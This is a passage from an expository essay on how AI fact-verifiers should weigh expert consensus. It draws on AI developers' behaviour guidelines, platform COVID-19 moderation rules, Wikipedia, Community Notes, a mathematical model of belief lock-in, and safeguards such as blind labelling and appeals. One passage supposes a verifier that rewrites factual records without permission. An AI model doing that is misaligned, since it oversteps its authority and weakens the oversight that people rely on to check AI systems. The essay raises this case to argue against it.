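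Anthropic comes closest to endorsing a separate estimate. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, says Claude should match its confidence to the evidence even when this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". It says Claude should disagree with experts when it has good reason, and it counts deliberately vague answers that avoid controversy as a breach of honesty. It also says Claude should be wary of promoting its own views, because it talks to so many people that it could make their opinions more alike.

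The constitution is much more restrictive about action. Under it, Claude should not undermine people's ability to oversee and correct AI systems, even if Claude is confident in its reasoning. That passage isn't about factual records, but people use records to check AI systems, so a verifier that rewrote them without permission would weaken the oversight Anthropic wants to protect.

A verifier that only reports the consensus could also meet this standard of honesty. Askell and colleagues allow Claude to explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, because the context is clear and the user can still ask about that. By the same reasoning, if a verifier rates a claim as likely to be true, it can honestly report that health authorities reject the claim, but not that the claim is false.

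OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) told its models to answer factual questions by emphasising the positions with the strongest scientific support. On topics with several perspectives, it told them to give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". Acceptance and evidence usually go together, but in 1989 the bacterial theory of ulcers had good evidence and little acceptance. The instruction doesn't settle which should count for more.

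OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision in October 2026, organised around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new edition similar to the previous one in philosophy and practice. He quotes a new passage warning that a model which privately decides "what future society should choose" undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment. The passage concerns people's wishes and choices more than facts, but it fits the difference between the grants, because a verifier that changes the record decides for people, while one that shows its estimate gives them something to consider.

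### Rules that platforms have used

On 8 February 2021, after consulting the World Health Organization (WHO) and others, Facebook added several claims about COVID-19 to the list it would remove, including the claim that the disease was man-made. Virologists had argued against this claim in 2020, saying that the virus's genome showed no sign of engineering. But investigations into the virus's origin were continuing. In March the head of the WHO said that all hypotheses remained open, and in May eighteen scientists wrote in the journal *Science* that a laboratory accident and a natural origin were both still viable. Facebook stopped removing the claim on 26 May, the day President Biden announced that he had given US intelligence agencies 90 days to report on the question.

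Facebook's reversal shows that its rule had gone further than the evidence allowed, but not where the virus came from. A virus can escape from a laboratory without being man-made, and in their report that August, most of the agencies judged with low confidence that nobody had engineered this one. A verifier with a separate estimate could have rated the man-made claim unlikely throughout those months without anyone deleting a post.

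From May 2020, YouTube banned videos that contradicted what the WHO or local health authorities said about treating, preventing, diagnosing or transmitting COVID-19. Moderators didn't have to judge the science themselves, and the rule changed whenever the official advice did, while Facebook had to amend its list. But YouTube also adopted the authorities' mistakes. In March 2020 the WHO announced on Twitter that COVID-19 was "NOT airborne". That July, 239 scientists supported an open letter asking health authorities to take airborne spread seriously, and by the end of 2021 the WHO's own guidance described airborne spread. Read literally, YouTube's rule would have banned a video making the scientists' case in 2020, though the company made exceptions for scientific and educational material. YouTube retired the last of its separate COVID-19 rules in December 2024.

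Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires editors to base articles on reliable published sources, even when they are sure the sources are wrong. Where good sources disagree, editors describe the disagreement and give each view space in proportion to its prominence in those sources. Editors accept in one essay on the site that a Wikipedia of Galileo's time would have presented the Sun's motion round the Earth as fact. The policy is close to a verifier that reports only the consensus, and it has the same delay in correcting errors. But Wikipedia has two advantages over Facebook's rule. An article can describe a rejected theory at length without endorsing it, and the page history normally keeps every earlier version, so anyone can undo a bad change.

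Community Notes relies on its human raters instead of an official body. The core of its published algorithm predicts each rating as

average rating + rater's generosity + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant).

Suppose the average rating is 0.5, with "helpful" counted as 1 and "unhelpful" as 0. Two groups of raters are equally generous but have opposite viewpoints, +1 and −1. If only the +1 group finds a note helpful, the formula fits best when the note has a slant of 0.5 and a quality of 0. If both groups find it helpful, the slant is 0 and the quality is 0.5. Community Notes has generally required a quality of about 0.4 to show a note, so the first note would stay hidden and the second would appear.

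The formula protects well against a partisan majority, because a thousand more votes from one side won't get a one-sided note shown. But it doesn't catch an error that both sides share. In 1980, doctors of every political view would have approved a note saying that bacteria can't live in the stomach. A correct note that one side dislikes will also stay hidden, and a small group could exploit this by coordinating its ratings to look like a bloc whose approval the algorithm requires.

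### How verdicts become the next labels

Developers sometimes train a new verifier directly on an old one's verdicts, as in self-training on majority votes. The verdicts can also influence the labels indirectly. Labellers may look up a claim, see the verifier's verdict and agree with it. Journalists may repeat the verdict in articles that the next developer collects as evidence. A platform may delete posts that the verifier rejects, so the next training set contains less disagreement than there was among people.

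An error on Wikipedia once became its own supporting evidence. In 2008 an American student edited the article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say it was also called the "Brazilian aardvark", a name he had made up as a joke. Newspapers repeated the name, and Wikipedia editors later cited one of the newspaper articles as the source for it. A verifier that counted the newspapers as independent evidence would have scored the claim as true, although every report traced back to the student's edit.

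This kind of feedback also makes a verifier look better than it is. Suppose it is wrong about 100 of 1,000 claims, and labellers who work alone would notice 80 of those errors. If they see the verdict first and adopt it half the time, they will notice only 40. The verifier's measured error rate falls from 8% to 4%, even though its answers haven't changed. If the developer then trains the next verifier on these labels, it will learn 60 of the errors instead of 20.

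### When an echo outweighs new evidence

If feedback preserves an error for long enough, it could lead to lock-in, in which people hold a false belief so confidently, and pass it on so reliably, that ordinary evidence no longer corrects it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of how this could happen between an AI and its users.

In the model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate the same number. In each round, every participant takes a new measurement with its own random error. They keep these measurements private and share only their overall beliefs, each an estimate with a level of confidence. Each person combines their own measurements with the AI's latest belief. The AI combines its measurements with the latest beliefs of all the people, who don't talk to each other.

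Participants can discount the confidence others state. The AI multiplies each person's confidence by a trust weight, λ₁, and each person multiplies the AI's confidence by another, λ₂. A weight of 1 leaves the stated confidence unchanged, and 0.1 reduces it to a tenth. Each estimate then counts in proportion to its discounted confidence.

The participants mistakenly treat each other's beliefs as independent evidence. Ann's measurement influences the AI's belief, which she then takes as new evidence, so she counts her own measurement again. She then passes her increased confidence back to the AI.

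The effect depends on how much of the confidence survives a round trip. If the AI's confidence rises by one unit, each person adds λ₂ units to their own. The AI then takes back λ₁λ₂ units from each of them, for a total of

G = (N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

If G is less than 1, the echo fades and everyone's estimate approaches the true value. If G is more than 1, the echo grows with every trip. At G = 1.1, for example, 200 rounds (100 round trips) multiply the initial confidence by nearly 14,000, while the real evidence has grown only 200-fold. The earliest measurements have had the most time to echo, so they swamp everything that arrives later. Qiu and colleagues prove that the chance of the group's estimate converging on the true value is then zero. (They also prove a version for any network of trust, in which the condition is that the network as a whole amplifies beliefs.)

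The threshold can be low. With 100 people, G exceeds 1 when both weights are above 0.1. Qiu and colleagues caution that people tend to trust each individual less as a group grows, so a large population won't necessarily pass the threshold. People also check facts, and the AI may have sources of knowledge that don't depend on its users, both of which make lock-in less likely.

Although the group has zero chance of reaching the exact value, it could settle very close to it. The model's equations imply that the final estimate is about as accurate as an honest average of the first 2(G + 1)/(G − 1) rounds. At G = 1.1 that is 42 rounds, which could be plenty, but at G = 4 it is only about three. A group with many members and small random errors might therefore end up with an almost correct estimate and far too much confidence in it.

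Early evidence with a shared error is a more serious problem for a verifier, and the model leaves it out. If the first rounds all used something like the flawed 1954 study of stomach samples, feedback would preserve its conclusion even after better methods arrived. Without feedback, better measurements would gradually correct it. But if every later measurement had the same fault, the group would settle on the wrong answer with or without feedback.

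### Evidence from simulations and chat records

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the feedback with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, which played 100 people and an authority they consulted. The topics were four opinions, such as the view that population decline will be good for future generations, from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. In each round, the authority read everyone's beliefs and announced a summary, and the people updated their beliefs according to how much they had been told to trust it. Another model placed every belief on a scale from 0 to 1.

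On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the scale, around 0.1 or 0.9. On the legacy of the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, beliefs began in two opposing clusters, with an overall average near 0.5. After 200 rounds, they were tightly clustered around 0.9. Qiu and colleagues report the same pattern across eight runs.

The simulation shows that this feedback can eliminate disagreement among copies of a language model, but it is weak evidence about people. Shao's simulated groups agreed far more often than the human groups they were modelled on. The shift to 0.9 may also reflect the biases of GPT-4.1-Nano, which simulated every participant. The topics were matters of opinion and the participants received no new evidence, so the simulation couldn't test whether a false belief would persist after being refuted.

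Qiu and colleagues looked for the effect in real use by analyzing WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They removed 97,809 conversations that looked automated, extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the rest and sorted them into nested clusters. Their main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

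They measured diversity by picking pairs of concepts at random and finding the smallest cluster that contained both. If T is the number of concepts in the tree and c is the size of that cluster, then

diversity = 1 − log(average of T/c) / log T.

The diversity score ranges from 0, when all the concepts are identical, to 1, when they are all unrelated. In a tree of a million concepts, the score is 0.5 if pairs typically share a cluster of 1,000.

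If chatting with AI narrows people's ideas, diversity should fall over time. It fell for users of GPT-4 on the value-related concepts, but rose for users of GPT-3.5. Both trends were statistically significant, so the evidence is mixed.

The second test used the dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. A newer version has usually learned from more recent human data, so if feedback matters, the trend in diversity should bend downwards at the switch. It did at all three switches in the main analysis. The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users, controlling for the individual user, the date and several other factors. The estimated effect of new versions on diversity was negative on all six measures but statistically significant on only two, and the main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07).

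There are only three dates, and something else may have changed at the same time, such as the tasks people brought to a new version. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and write that they aren't yet certain why the drops occurred. WildChat also records what people typed, which can become less varied without anyone's beliefs changing, let alone becoming false. The data give a developer a reason to watch for feedback, but they don't show that lock-in has happened.

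### Safeguards

The best-supported safeguard is to have people label a claim before they see the verifier's verdict. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced readers were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Labels collected when the suggestion was wrong would mostly have recorded the AI's mistakes.

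The lock-in model suggests that blinding even some labellers would help. Suppose a verifier learns from 100 labellers with weights of λ₁ = 0.1 and λ₂ = 0.2, so G is 2. If 60 of them label without seeing its verdicts, only the other 40 feed those verdicts back through their labels, and G falls to 0.8. The estimates will then converge on the truth, but the verifier will still count the same evidence about five times, so blinding everyone is better.

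However, labellers who never see the verifier's evidence can't learn from it. Huang and colleagues' specialists corrected many of their labels after verifiers challenged them. A developer can get both benefits by collecting a blind label first, then showing the labeller the verifier's evidence and recording any change as a second label. Test scores should be calculated from the blind labels. The second labels may be more accurate and can go into the record if each is marked to show that the labeller had seen the verdict.

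Entries should also be dated and reversible. The record of each change should include the old verdict, the new one, the reason, and the name or code of whoever made it. If a verdict is wrong, the developer can restore the earlier entry and find the labels that people produced after seeing the bad one. The support for this comes mostly from practice and theory. Wikipedia keeps page histories, and the revision rule that recovers best from corrected errors needs the rejected possibilities to remain available. Reversibility has limits, because restoring a deleted post doesn't reach the people who would have read it earlier.

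Dissent needs similar protection, so the record should keep rejected claims and the evidence for them, as well as vote splits and reasons. A developer can also track how many entries have recorded dissent. In Qiu and colleagues' simulation, diversity was already falling before the group settled, so a sudden drop in that number after a new verifier's release could be an early warning. The drop could also mean that someone had settled a question, as when most geologists accepted plate tectonics in the 1960s. The developer should check whether the dissent disappeared after new evidence arrived or only after a new verdict.

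Someone should review old claims on a schedule, even if nobody has challenged them. In the medical counts, many conclusions changed when reviewers returned to them, and Azoulay and colleagues' work suggests that potential critics sometimes stay away. In April 2023, Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's content decisions, similarly recommended that Meta reassess each of the roughly 80 COVID-19 claims it was still removing. If a record has 10,000 entries and its reviewers can handle 500 a year, working through them in order would take 20 years. It would be better to spend perhaps half the effort on old entries that rest on opinion or a single study, and the other half on entries chosen at random. Because the verifier doesn't influence the random selection, reviewing those entries can reveal errors that the verifier shares with its labels.

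People outside the process also need a way to appeal. In January 2021 the Oversight Board overturned Facebook's removal of a French post that criticised a government agency for refusing to authorise hydroxychloroquine as a COVID-19 treatment. The Board found that Facebook's rule was too vague and that the post was unlikely to cause imminent harm. It did not find that the drug worked. An appeal can therefore correct a bad use of authority even when the consensus is right.

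Appeals about a verifier's record should go to a panel of people who had no part in the original decision, and the panel should publish its reasons. To stop organised groups from swamping it, the panel can require appellants to present new evidence or identify a specific fault in how the old evidence was handled before it reopens a claim. It should count repeats of the same objection as one. When an appeal fails, its evidence should stay with the entry, like any other unresolved anomaly.
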